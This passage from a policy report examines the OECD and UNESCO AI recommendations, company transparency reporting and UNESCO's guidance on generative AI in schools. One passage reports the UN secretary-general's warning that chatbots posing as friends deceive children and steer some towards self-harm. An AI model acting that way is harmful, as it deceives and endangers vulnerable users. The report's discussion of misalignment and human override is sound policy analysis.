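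| False information | Not mentioned | AI actors address disinformation that AI amplifies; mechanisms protect "information integrity" where technically feasible | Realistic synthetic text, images and video |
| Misuse | Covered only under safety | Safeguards also cover intentional misuse and uses nobody intended | People can turn general-purpose systems to new tasks |
| Risk management | Part of the safety principle | Part of accountability, and extended to labour and intellectual property rights | It applies to all the principles |
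| Environment | "Protecting natural environments" | Adds "environmental sustainability" | Growing concern, including about AI's energy and water use |

The OECD explained its provision on harmful systems by citing the discussions at Bletchley about humans losing control of AI. The Declaration itself was vague on the subject, and the provision, which the OECD's adherents accepted six months later, is more practical. It is still qualified by "as appropriate", and it is easier to apply to a diagnostic program that a hospital can switch off than to an open-weight model, which nobody can recall once it is released.

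One change both broadened and weakened the provision on explanations. The 2019 text said that people harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge the result using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The new version extends plain explanations to everyone the system affects and adds the sources of data, but only "where feasible and useful". People who want to challenge an output should still receive information that enables them to do so, though the text no longer specifies that it must be easy to understand. The new wording may be easier to follow for a company whose own engineers cannot fully explain its model.

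### Who has accepted it, and what they owe

The OECD's overview page still listed 47 adherents in late November 2026, the same number as in May 2024, but that figure is probably out of date. It includes eight non-member countries: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025), which counts ten adherents from outside the OECD. With the 38 members, the total is 48 if those ten include the EU and 49 if the EU is counted separately.

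One practical benefit of adherence is that it helps a country qualify for the Global Partnership on AI. Canada and France founded the partnership in 2020 to support research and pilot projects, and it merged its work with the OECD's in July 2024. New members must adhere to the Recommendation, show that they are promoting responsible AI at home and abroad, and pay €20,000 a year, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the partnership to 46 countries. India, Serbia and Senegal also belong, although none of them was an adherent at the end of 2023, so the condition seems to affect only new members.

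The Recommendation is non-binding because it was made under Article 5(b) of the OECD's founding convention, which it cites in its opening and which provides for recommendations. Governments could instead have chosen a decision under Article 5(a), which would have been binding, at least for members.

The only firm reporting duty falls on the OECD's Digital Policy Committee, not on individual governments. In 2019 the Council told the committee to report on implementation within five years. The 2024 revision requires it to report again within five years and "at least every ten years thereafter", so the next report is due by May 2029 and the one after that could come as late as 2039. Ten years is a very long interval for this subject, since the OECD's own policy work on AI began only in 2016. The committee may report more often, and it approved two interim reports in 2021 and 2023, but it is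 not required to do so.

### What the 2024 report found

The report of April 2024 relied mainly on a survey that the OECD has run since 2020. Twice a year, the OECD invites officials in about 70 countries and other jurisdictions to describe their AI policies, including budgets and target groups, for a public database. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives, of which adherents had reported 850. Forty-one adherents, or nearly nine in ten, had a national AI strategy, and three more were writing one. In 2017 only a few countries had such a strategy.

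Some of the measures in the report are binding. Dutch public authorities must assess an algorithm's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and Canadian federal institutions must publish an impact assessment before launching an automated system that makes or supports administrative decisions. On human rights in general, though, the OECD found that adherents had issued "primarily non-binding guidelines".

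Governments also appear to have been keener to promote AI than to restrain it. The database held about 400 initiatives on data, computing and other infrastructure, 290 on research and more than 200 on skills. It held over 300 on inclusive growth and well-being, a heading that also covers help for small firms to adopt AI. The report gives no such totals for transparency, safety or accountability.

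For each of the ten principles and recommendations, the report concludes that "evidence indicates progress". The evidence is mostly examples that governments supplied about themselves. It shows that they were active, but not whether their policies worked. The OECD noted that few adherents had arrangements for evaluating their strategies. The report does not name any government that had done too little.

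It is even harder to tell how much of this activity the Recommendation caused. Adherents reported an average of about 18 initiatives each, compared with about seven for the other jurisdictions, but most adherents are rich countries, which would probably have more AI policies anyway and more officials to fill in surveys. Direct borrowing is better evidence of the Recommendation's influence. Italy, South Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on the principles in their national strategies, and Britain and Israel reflected them in their own principles for regulators. The Council of Europe used the OECD's definition in its AI treaty.

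In December 2023 the OECD also sent government delegates a questionnaire about their difficulties and opinions. The report states that "most Adherents" saw cybersecurity and disinformation as the main risks of advanced AI, but only seven respondents answered that question. Seventeen answered the question about opportunities, where productivity came first. Both results are weak evidence of what adherents as a whole think, since 46 countries and the EU were eligible to reply.

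### What companies report under the Hiroshima code

The Recommendation is addressed partly to companies, but companies do not formally adhere to it. The OECD reaches them more directly in two other ways. The newer one grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7, a group of seven large democracies, launched in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, including reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-generated content. The G7 then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies followed the code. The OECD developed a reporting framework, which was launched at the Paris summit in February 2025.

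Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, describe the original version as 39 questions in seven groups:

1. how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
2. how it manages them and keeps information secure
3. what it publishes about its systems' abilities and limits
4. who is in charge, and how the organisation handles incidents
5. how it marks AI-generated content
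6. what safety research it does or pays for
7. how its work benefits people and society

Most of the questions are open-ended, and organisations could answer at any length. Reports in the first year ran from 9 to 60 pages.

At the end of November 2026, the OECD's public list had 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first year, while Meta and xAI did not. There were no Chinese companies, which the original rules excluded by requiring an organisation to be based in a country that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership, or adhered to the Recommendation. The list also includes a Korean preparatory school, which has reported in both years, and the operator of the Paris metro. France had no reports in 2025 and ten in 2026, when it held the G7 presidency, so political encouragement probably matters.

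Encouragement does not always get organisations to report on time, though. When the OECD (2026) launched a second version of the framework in May, it published the names of 55 organisations that had pledged to complete a report. It asked for submissions by 1 September for its next review, but by the end of November only about 20 of the 55 had a report among that year's. Mistral, which had also failed to publish the safety framework it promised at Seoul, was among those missing. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so the others may just be late.

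The OECD praised much of what it found in the first 20 reports. Its summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, describes firms using adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and developers of very capable models setting thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Tools for tracing AI-generated content, such as watermarks, were still rare outside the larger firms. Several participants said the exercise had helped them internally because legal, technical and executive staff had to agree on who did what.

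Bogen and colleagues, who studied 24 reports and surveyed 110 people, also saw value in the framework but found the reports hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Some wrote as developers and others as users of AI. Several marked questions as not applicable. A customer choosing between two suppliers would often find that they had answered the same question about different things.

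A more basic problem is that the OECD, by its own account, does not review or verify reports before publishing them. It also says that taking part does not certify that an organisation follows the code. A false report would be embarrassing if a journalist or former employee exposed it, but the framework has no procedure for finding one.

The companies also choose which risks to discuss. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined what 200 of the world's largest listed companies say about AI risk in public documents (*Unmitigated?*). Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. These documents were not Hiroshima reports, and the sample leaves out several leading developers because they are not listed on a stock exchange. Still, the findings suggest that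 open-ended disclosure may leave out important risks. Saeri and colleagues want companies to state which risks they face and which measures address each one.

Participants strongly opposed ranking the reports, arguing that this could penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. Their concern about honesty is reasonable, because a company that admits a weakness might score below one that keeps quiet about it. But when no one verifies the reports, comparison is one of the few ways left to put pressure on companies. The OECD could at least show which questions each company had answered fully, which would reward candour.

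The second version should make comparison easier, because it separates model developers, application developers and organisations that only deploy AI, and asks each the questions most relevant to its role. It also covers AI agents. The OECD designed it particularly to attract small and medium-sized firms, and the names on the 2026 list suggest that it is attracting them. However, more reports from small firms may not help anyone judge the developers of the most dangerous models.

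### Complaints through National Contact Points

The older OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises let an outsider start a case against a company. In them, governments recommend standards of conduct to companies on subjects such as human rights, employment and the environment. The Guidelines do not bind companies, but a separate, binding OECD Decision obliges every government that accepts the Guidelines to set up a National Contact Point, an office that promotes them and handles complaints.

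A trade union that believes a multinational's recruitment software unfairly rejects disabled applicants can complain to the National Contact Point, normally in the country where the problem arose. The union does not have to prove that the company broke a law. If the office decides that the complaint deserves further examination, it offers to mediate. Finally, it publishes a statement, which may record an agreement or, if there is none, recommend what the company should do. It cannot fine the company, award compensation or force it to take part. The main pressure is publicity, though a critical statement may also matter to investors and public buyers.

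Until recently, a complainant had little to cite that dealt specifically with AI. Governments revised the Guidelines in 2023 to include firmer expectations about the harmful effects of technology, and the OECD (2026) followed with its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Due diligence means that a company continually looks for harm it may cause or contribute to, tries to prevent or reduce it, and accounts for what it has done. The guidance is meant for companies that develop or use AI. Two OECD committees, on which member governments sit, approved it in January 2026, which gives it somewhat more political backing than a staff paper, but it isn't a Recommendation.

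The Australian National Contact Point's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* calls the OECD's guidance the most comprehensive available on managing AI risk. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that lobbied for a stronger text, was disappointed. Its *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* welcomes the risk-based approach but criticises the guidance for failing to identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment. Both may be right, since guidance can set out a thorough process for managing risks without identifying enough of them.

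The process may be the more useful part for a complainant, because it is hard to show that a company lacked "accountability" but much easier to show that it never checked its recruitment software for bias before using it. The guidance could therefore make the Guidelines more precise in practice, if National Contact Points are willing to rely on it.

### Whether the principles are too general to fail

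The most serious criticism of the Recommendation is that its principles are so general that no government can fail to meet them. Some adherents came close to making this criticism in the 2024 report, where their main complaint was that the principles were hard to turn into practical measures because they are high-level and wide-ranging. Several thought that dealing with AI's risks would also require regulation.

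*Evolving with innovation*, a post on the OECD's website, defends the use of non-binding principles. It argues that they let countries with different cultures and economies adapt them at a manageable pace. It says adopting them is nevertheless "a strong commitment by governments", which often leads to new or amended laws. The post also argues that the principles deal with tangible risks, such as cyber attacks and breaches of privacy, rather than hypothetical ones. This last claim is somewhat at odds with the 2024 report, in which the OECD justified the provision on overriding harmful systems by citing fears of losing control.

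The defence is convincing as an explanation of why so many governments accepted the text and borrowed from it. A common definition is useful even without enforcement, because companies that work in several countries then face fewer conflicting rules. The defence is much less convincing about the commitment. If each government decides how and when to carry out the principles and how to describe the results, outsiders can hardly tell whether its commitment is strong or weak.

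The OECD could narrow that gap without imposing a binding duty. Some adherents have already asked for benchmarking and better monitoring of progress. Under the Recommendation, governments should encourage internationally comparable indicators and gather evidence on how far they have implemented the principles. The OECD also began work on an AI index in 2023. It could use these tools to publish each country's results, even when they are poor, well before the next report is due in 2029.

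## The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI: voluntary content, compulsory reporting

UNESCO's Recommendation is much longer than the OECD's and in places more definite. UNESCO's members agreed in November 2021 that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, whereas the OECD's principles rule out no particular use. UNESCO's members are also legally required to submit the text to their own authorities and report on what they did about it. The OECD does not require individual governments to report.

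### What the member states adopted

The General Conference commissioned the text in November 2019. Experts nominated by governments negotiated the draft online over ten days in April and June 2021. About 300 people from 102 member states took part, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021). The resulting text has 141 numbered paragraphs, most arranged on three levels.

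| Level | Purpose | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 values | Ideals that should shape laws and policies | Human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; peaceful, just and interconnected societies |
| 10 principles | More concrete versions of the values | Proportionality and doing no harm; safety and security; fairness; sustainability; privacy; human oversight; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; awareness and literacy; adaptive governance that involves many groups |
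| 11 policy areas | What governments should do | Ethical impact assessment; governance; data; development and international cooperation; environment; gender; culture; education and research; communication and information; economy and labour; health and social well-being |

UNESCO (2021) describes AI systems as processing data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", and mentions machine reasoning as well as machine learning. It declines to give a single definition of AI because any definition would have to change with the technology. It defines "AI actor" more broadly than the OECD does, to include end-users. A patient who consults a symptom-checking app is an AI actor for UNESCO, but the OECD would normally treat her as a stakeholder.

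The Recommendation addresses governments as both regulators and users of AI. This matters most for surveillance, where the government is often the user.

### Where the text is more specific than the OECD's

Paragraph 26 contains the Recommendation's best-known sentence: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour in many areas of life and treating them better or worse as a result. The sentence has no "as appropriate" and no exception for national security. Gabriela Ramos, who spoke for UNESCO on the text, called such technologies invasive but named no country or company, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. A Recommendation can't ban anything, so the newspaper's headline is too strong in describing a norm that "bans" these uses.

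The Recommendation also defines neither mass surveillance nor social scoring. Suppose a city's police install cameras in a railway station that compare every face with a list of 200 wanted people. A campaigner would call this mass surveillance because the cameras scan everyone, but the police would reply that they are looking for only 200 people. The text allows both readings. Similarly, a bank's credit score based on repayments is probably not social scoring, and one that also counted a customer's friends and political posts probably would be, but the text gives no criterion for telling them apart.

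Paragraph 36 reads: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." "As a rule" allows exceptions, and some are sensible, such as a car's automatic emergency brake, which has to act before any driver could approve it. But an army could use the same words to defend a weapon that fires by itself. It could also argue that the Recommendation doesn't cover weapons, since paragraph 1 limits the text to matters within UNESCO's mandate. Paragraph 26 is stricter, calling without exception for "final human determination" wherever a decision may involve life and death.

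Several less famous passages are also more exact than anything the OECD's adherents accepted.

| Subject | What should happen | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | Humans always take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment | How thoroughly a doctor must check the machine's advice |
| Legal personality | No country gives AI systems legal personality; responsibility stays with people or organisations | How to divide it between developer and user |
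| Decisions affecting rights | People can learn the reasons and put their case to a named member of staff who can correct the result | How quickly, and at whose expense |
| Contact with machines | Users can tell that they are dealing with AI, refuse, and ask for a human | Whether the human must be equally easy to reach |
| Environment | Nobody uses AI where the environmental damage is disproportionate | Who measures the damage |
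| Exports | Developers keep to their home country's ethical standards when they sell abroad | What applies if the home country has none |

AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decision-making, welcomed the Recommendation's passages on mass surveillance and the rights of affected people as language "sorely missing" from the European Commission's draft AI Act. Governments may have accepted such language more easily because it would not bind them. UNESCO's text only advises against social scoring, while the EU's final Act is binding and, as Golpayegani and colleagues note, prohibits it as an unacceptable risk.

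Some of the Recommendation's firmest wording repeats duties that governments already have. It uses "must" for respecting human rights and privacy, which treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already protect. A state that has joined the Covenant is still bound by the Covenant even though UNESCO's text is voluntary, and paragraph 141 confirms that the Recommendation changes no existing legal duty.

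### What is voluntary and what is compulsory

The legal position has four parts, the first from the resolution adopting the text and the others from UNESCO's constitution.

1. **The content is voluntary.** The General Conference recommended that members apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis", including through legislation where necessary. A government that passes no law breaches nothing.
2. **Submission is compulsory.** The one-year limit in Article IV runs from the end of the session. The session ended on 24 November 2021, so members had until 24 November 2022.
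3. **Reporting is compulsory.** Under Article VIII, each member "shall submit" reports on the action it has taken, when and how the General Conference decides.
4. **The General Conference must consider the reports.** It may choose to work from summaries.

The duties bind because the constitution is a treaty, which states accept when they join.

The obligations to submit and report are very light. The constitution does not require the competent authorities to debate the text or the government to recommend anything. A ministry could meet its obligations in full by sending the Recommendation to parliament with a note advising no action, then reporting to UNESCO that it had taken none. A government that never sent a report would be in breach even if it had outlawed mass surveillance.

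The duty to submit is still of some use. It puts the text in front of people who did not negotiate it, such as members of a parliamentary committee, some of whom may want to act on it. A journalist or campaign group can also ask a ministry when it submitted the Recommendation and to whom. These are factual questions, and few of the promises made at Bletchley can be checked so simply.

### What happens when a state does not report

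UNESCO's constitution sets no penalty for failing to report. A member loses its vote in the General Conference only if it owes more than its total contributions for the current and previous years, and the Conference may still let it vote if it fell behind for reasons beyond its control. A member can be suspended from UNESCO only if it has been suspended from the UN.

Legal action is possible in theory but unlikely. Disputes about the meaning of the constitution go to the International Court of Justice or an arbitral tribunal, whichever the General Conference chooses. But a missing report seldom raises a question of meaning, and it is hard to see which other state it injures. UNESCO also has little room to investigate, because Article I prohibits it from intervening in essentially domestic matters. A member that leaves, as the United States is about to, is no longer bound by the duties.

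A government that does not report normally faces no consequence beyond being missing from the reports that other members read. This would be embarrassing if most members had replied, but hardly noticeable otherwise. However, the response rate and overall results for reporting on the AI Recommendation are hard to find. UNESCO gives much more publicity to the number of countries taking part in its voluntary assessments. Without the reporting figures, outsiders cannot tell whether governments treat reporting as compulsory. UNESCO could publish a list of the members that had not replied at almost no expense, and this would put more pressure on them than anything in its constitution.

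### Readiness assessments

The Recommendation also asked UNESCO to develop two tools, which UNESCO launched in Prague on 13 December 2022. One, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, is used to judge how prepared a country is to carry out the Recommendation. UNESCO explains that governments need different kinds of help because their institutions and capacities differ widely.

The assessment combines a questionnaire with national consultations and covers five "dimensions". UNESCO (2025) submitted findings from it to a UN commission on science and technology.

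| Dimension | Country | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | Chile | Ministries coordinated poorly on the quality and sharing of data |
| Social and cultural | Senegal | Tools trained on data from French-speaking cities worked badly for rural areas and local languages |
| Scientific and educational | South Africa | 15% of people had basic computer skills, against about 44% worldwide |
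| Economic | Indonesia | Research and development received 0.2% of GDP |
| Technical and infrastructural | Kenya | 17% of rural people had an internet connection, against 44% in towns |

Most of these findings concern a country's capacity to use AI more than its willingness to restrain it, partly because UNESCO was writing about science and innovation. A country could become readier for AI by improving its broadband, research budget and computer skills, while also building the kind of surveillance system that the Recommendation opposes.

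While India was still working on its assessment, The Mainstream reported UNESCO's Eunsong Kim as saying that ten countries had finished theirs and 72 had one under way. Laos was due to launch its report in January 2026, according to a UNESCO notice (2026), and India launched its own in February, so at least twelve countries have probably finished by now.

Outside funders pay for much of this work. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, has funded projects covering 15 countries, the Japanese government 24 and the European Commission 18. If no country appears twice, these three funders account for 57 of the "over 70" countries that UNESCO counted in November 2025. Governments may therefore be taking part because someone else is paying. That makes participation a weak sign of commitment, though it is no reason to distrust the findings.

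Chile was the first country to finish its assessment, in under a year. According to indicelatam.cl, UNESCO hired a Chilean consulting firm, Foresight, which worked directly with the government. Besides poor coordination between ministries, UNESCO's *Chile* (2023) reports that there were no policies on AI and the environment, and too little information about how technology affected children, women and sexual minorities. A minister could act on these specific weaknesses, but it is less clear whether Chile changed any law or policy because of them. The same uncertainty applies to other countries.

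- **El Salvador** has advanced its national AI plans since receiving its report. But Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* lists data protection and cybersecurity laws among the country's existing strengths, so the assessment did not produce those.
- **Cambodia** was already working on legislation and taking part in regional talks on AI when its assessors described its progress in the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026).
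- **Colombia** has built the Recommendation into its national strategies and policies, according to its own representative at an event described in iMOVE's *Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. This concerns the Recommendation in general, and a government is not the best judge of its own record.

An assessment may also support a policy that a government has already chosen. India's report combines a diagnosis with policy recommendations, according to Outlook Business' *Tier II and III cities lag in AI awareness*. Before the report appeared, Abhishek Singh, head of India's national AI programme, said the exercise was meant to promote innovation with light-touch regulation. The assessors may have reached that conclusion independently, but a different one would have been awkward. India's technology ministry launched the report jointly with UNESCO at the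 New Delhi summit, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment* (2026).

The assessments are still likely to be more informative than the compulsory reports, because consultants and UNESCO staff take part, people outside government can give evidence, and the results are public. But the Recommendation offers the tool only to "interested" members, so a government has to ask for an assessment, and those with the most to hide can decline.

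### Ethical impact assessments

The second tool examines a particular AI system rather than a whole country. A welfare ministry that followed the Recommendation and wanted software to detect benefit fraud could use the tool as follows.

The ministry would first ask whether it needed AI, and then which method suited the task. It would look for effects on human rights, poor and vulnerable claimants, workers and the environment, and let the public take part. If the software would violate the state's human rights obligations, the ministry should prohibit it. Otherwise the developer would test it broadly before release, in real-world conditions if necessary, and outsiders would review it. The ministry would keep monitoring the software in use.

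This is demanding, and the first question is particularly valuable because officials who have already bought a system rarely want to ask it. The Recommendation also calls on governments to put the procedure in a regulatory framework, especially for public authorities. If they make it binding law, a claimant might be able to challenge a ministry that skipped a step. Until then the assessment is voluntary, and ministries need only open it to the public "where appropriate". A European Commission project is helping to pilot the tool, alongside the readiness assessment, in 18 countries. The pilots can show whether officials find the tool workable, but a harder test would be whether any of them abandoned a system because of what they found.

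### What near-universal agreement is worth

UNESCO's main claim for the Recommendation is that almost every government accepted it. Audrey Azoulay, UNESCO's director-general at the time, recalled that many had thought agreement among 193 states "extremely hard if not impossible", and called it a victory for multilateralism, according to Global Issues' *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021). Golpayegani and colleagues call the Recommendation the only international document on AI with consensus among all recognised countries. This slightly overstates the case, since the United States was not a UNESCO member in 2021.

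Consensus gives the text some authority, because a government will find it harder to dismiss principles it accepted itself than principles a few rich democracies wrote without it. This matters especially for poorer countries, which the Recommendation describes as underrepresented in debates on AI ethics. Campaigners in nearly any country can also quote the Recommendation's sentence on mass surveillance to their ministers.

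However, the way governments adopted the text makes their consensus weaker evidence of support than a vote or signatures would be. UNESCO records that the General Conference adopted it "by acclamation", which means that nobody counted votes and no government had to state its position, even if it had doubts. Nearly half of the members had also sent no one to the expert negotiations, though they may have been content with the draft.

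A more basic objection is that governments with opposite practices could accept the same words. One government might forbid the police to use live facial recognition, while another might install it on every street and describe it as crime prevention. Both could accept a sentence against "mass surveillance", because each could decide for itself what the phrase meant. Natorski argues that although companies and campaigners take part in international work on AI, states still make the decisive choices in negotiating soft law and carrying it out. The governments that agreed the text therefore also judge whether they have followed it.

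The text gives them some room to do this, since under paragraph 65 policies should take account of "local customs and religious traditions". But the same sentence affirms the "precedence and universality of human rights", so a government can't fairly cite tradition to justify overriding them. In September 2026, at UNESCO's fourth global forum on AI ethics, the head of the Saudi data and AI authority, Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi, called for common principles with policies suited to national priorities and cultures. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) does not report him mentioning that human rights limit such differences.

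The objection is largely right about mass surveillance and social scoring, where the disagreement is about practice and the text defines neither term. It is weaker for the more precise passages. A country that granted legal personality to an AI system, or let software decide a patient's treatment without a human, would clearly depart from what it had accepted.

UNESCO's members could reduce the ambiguity without a new treaty. Article VIII lets the General Conference decide how governments report, so it could ask each government to define mass surveillance and explain why its largest monitoring systems do not meet that definition. Some governments would give evasive answers or none, but the others would have to give a definition that people in their countries could hold them to.

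## UNESCO's guidance on AI in education

UNESCO official Fengchun Miao and University College London professor Wayne Holmes wrote the *Guidance for generative AI in education and research*, which UNESCO published in September 2023. UNESCO publications of this kind carry a notice that the opinions are the authors' own and do not commit the organisation. Member states never voted on the guidance, so they have no duty to submit it to their authorities or report on it, duties they do have under the 2021 Recommendation.

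UNESCO's guidance proposes standards, but no government has agreed to meet them. Senior officials sometimes make the guidance sound weightier than it is. In the United Nations' *Remarks at the 2026 International Day of Education Celebrations* (2026), for example, the deputy secretary-general credited UNESCO with "setting standards for data privacy protection and age-appropriate use".

### Why UNESCO wrote it

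OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and pupils began using it long before most schools had decided how to respond. In May 2023 UNESCO surveyed more than 450 schools and universities and found that fewer than 10% had a policy or formal guidance on generative AI, according to an announcement reproduced by GCED Clearinghouse. All the institutions surveyed belonged to UNESCO's networks, according to DJS Research's *Less than 10% of educational institutions have formal guidance on generative AI*. Only two had rules that amounted to a ban.

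UNESCO also brought education ministers together that month. UN Geneva's *UNESCO unveils new AI roadmap for classrooms* (2023) describes this as the first global meeting of ministers on the risks and rewards of chatbots in classrooms. Most governments were still working out a response. Stefania Giannini, then UNESCO's head of education, complained that a new textbook needed far more checks and approvals than a chatbot to enter a classroom.

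### Seven steps for governments

The guidance sets out seven steps.

1. Join an international or regional data protection regime, or write a national one.
2. Adopt, or revise, a strategy on AI for the whole of government, and pay for it.
3. Put specific rules on the ethics of AI into effect.
4. Adjust or enforce copyright law to deal with AI-generated content.
5. Write rules for generative AI itself.
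6. Train teachers, researchers and others to use generative AI properly.
7. Think about its long-term effects on education and research.

Only the last two steps are mainly work for an education ministry. The first five need a data protection authority, a justice ministry or a parliament. An education minister reading the guidance in 2023 could do little about them except lobby colleagues. The order makes sense in principle, because a school can't protect pupils' data if national law lets companies use it freely. But if a country took the steps strictly in turn, its pupils would have been using chatbots for years before it trained any teachers.

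The guidance also calls on providers of generative AI to use lawful and trustworthy data, prevent discriminatory output, label AI-generated content, explain how their models work, state which users and purposes a tool suits, and give people a way to complain. It does not commit any company to these measures, and UNESCO has no authority over companies. The measures become binding only if a government writes them into law or a school system writes them into a contract.

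### Checking tools before schools use them

Under UNESCO's guidance, schools and universities should make sure before adopting a tool that it will do students no predictable harm, helps them learn, suits their age and abilities, and fits sound teaching methods. They should then keep monitoring it.

Few head teachers could do this alone, because a school can read a privacy policy and briefly try out a chatbot but can't inspect the training data or run a proper experiment. Two trials show what checking a tool's teaching value involves. CareersNews' *Generative AI and Schools requirements* gives the main results, which the OECD cites in its *Digital Education Outlook 2026*.

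- **Planning lessons.** Science teachers in England who used ChatGPT spent 31% less time on planning lessons and resources. The trial randomly divided 68 secondary schools into a group whose teachers used ChatGPT with a guide to it and a group whose teachers did without generative AI.
- **Tutoring.** An American trial randomly gave some of about 900 tutors an AI assistant that suggested what to say to pupils. Among the least experienced tutors, pass rates on short tests rose by nine percentage points. More experienced tutors gained less.

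Both results are encouraging, and both support the recommendation to check each tool for a particular purpose, since the tutoring assistant's benefit depended heavily on who used it. However, saving a teacher's time does not necessarily improve a lesson. Adults used the AI in both trials, so the results give no reason to think that a pupil learns more from talking to a chatbot alone, which is the use that worries UNESCO most.

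Trials like these take many months, and the company has usually replaced the model by the time the results are published. A ministry or an independent body could test products for a whole country and repeat the tests when a product changes. The guidance would have been more practical if it had given most of this work to ministries or independent bodies from the start.

### What UNESCO proposed at age 13

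The age limit attracted the most attention. UNESCO wanted countries to "carefully consider – and publicly deliberate" the right age for "independent conversations" with generative AI platforms, and recommended a minimum of 13. Euronews (2023) reported that this recommendation was a world first.

The guidance treats 13 as the minimum for whatever age limit each country chooses, and the limit applies to children who use a chatbot by themselves. A class of 11-year-olds could still try one with their teacher. UNESCO's own announcement, which also appears on GCED Clearinghouse, obscures this by describing "an age limit of 13 for the use of AI tools in the classroom". A ministry that read only the announcement could have banned supervised lessons that the guidance permits, without addressing younger children's use of chatbots alone at home.

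The age threshold of 13 comes from American privacy law. In 2023 ChatGPT's terms required users to be at least 13, and those under 18 to have a parent's permission. The guidance traces this threshold to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. Congress passed the law out of concern about data collection, 24 years before ChatGPT existed. The guidance offers no evidence that children become able to cope with a persuasive AI system at 13.

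Miao and Holmes acknowledged this weakness, noting that the law predates both social media and generative AI, and that many commentators think 13 is too young and want the age raised to 16. The EU's data protection law also uses 16 as the age at which children can consent to online services' use of their data without a parent, though member states may lower it to 13.

| Position | Main argument for it | Main argument against it |
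|---|---|---|
| 13 | Many online services already work to this age, so a government could adopt it quickly | It comes from a law about data, not from research on children and chatbots |
| 16 | It protects children through more of adolescence and matches the EU's default | Most secondary pupils in rich countries already use these tools, and many would lie about their age |
| No fixed age | The danger depends on the tool, the child and the supervision | Companies have no clear rule to follow, and children get little protection at home |

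Supporters of a higher minimum age can point to serious harms. In July 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned that machines posing as friends were already deceiving children and that some children were being steered towards self-harm, according to Xinhua's *How young is too young for AI?* (2026). He said that "we test every toy before it reaches a child". His comparison supports testing products more than it supports any particular age limit. An age limit of 16 would leave a chatbot that encourages self-harm on the market, and it would still be dangerous to 17-year-olds.

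An age limit of 16 would also prohibit a practice that is now common. More than two-thirds of secondary school pupils in high-income countries use generative AI for schoolwork, according to UNESCO figures published in January (UN Geneva, 2025). Pupils would probably keep using it without telling their teachers. This objection is weaker for a limit of 13, because fewer pupils below that age are in secondary school.

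How a company checks a user's age probably matters more than whether the limit is 13 or 16. If a child only has to type in a date of birth, neither limit will keep many children out. A reliable check may require identity documents or face scans, including from adults, which creates a privacy problem. The guidance leaves countries to decide whether self-reported age is good enough. It also recommends that they make providers responsible for verifying age and parents responsible for supervising children's independent use.

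A minimum age of 13 is defensible for children who use general-purpose chatbots on their own, mainly because a country with no rule could introduce it at once. It is a poor guide to what should happen in school, where a teacher can choose the tool and stop the conversation.

### School rules in Norway, France and China

National rules for schools have mostly moved towards the third position, with limits that depend on the school year and the kind of use. Under guidelines Norway announced in June 2026, pupils in grades one to seven generally get no access to generative AI. Those in grades eight to ten may use it gradually and cautiously, once their teachers know enough about it. Upper secondary pupils are expected to learn to use it well. France's 2025 framework allows pupils to use generative AI in class only from *quatrième* (roughly eighth grade), and only if the teacher limits, supervises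 and explains the use.

Pupils normally start grade eight in Norway and *quatrième* in France in the year they turn 13. The two governments therefore set almost the same age as UNESCO but applied it to a different activity.

| Case | UNESCO's guidance | Norway | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| An 11-year-old uses a chatbot in class with a teacher | The age limit does not apply | Generally no | No |
| A 14-year-old does the same | The age limit does not apply | Yes, cautiously, with a trained teacher | Yes, within limits |
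| A 12-year-old uses one alone at home | No | Outside the school rules | Outside the school rules |
| A 14-year-old uses one alone at home | Yes, unless the country sets a higher age | Outside the school rules | Outside the school rules |

Both countries are stricter than UNESCO in the classroom. But their school rules do not cover children at home, where the guidance recommended a limit, so that limit would require another law. The similar age is weak evidence that either government was following UNESCO, since in Norway, for instance, grade eight is the first year of lower secondary school.

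Norway's reasons were different too. Its prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that many young people could not read, write or do arithmetic well enough, and the government presented the restrictions as part of a return to basic skills after years of heavy screen use. The heavy screen use began before ChatGPT, so chatbots cannot have caused the whole decline. They could still make it harder to reverse if pupils have chatbots do the exercises meant to teach them to write.

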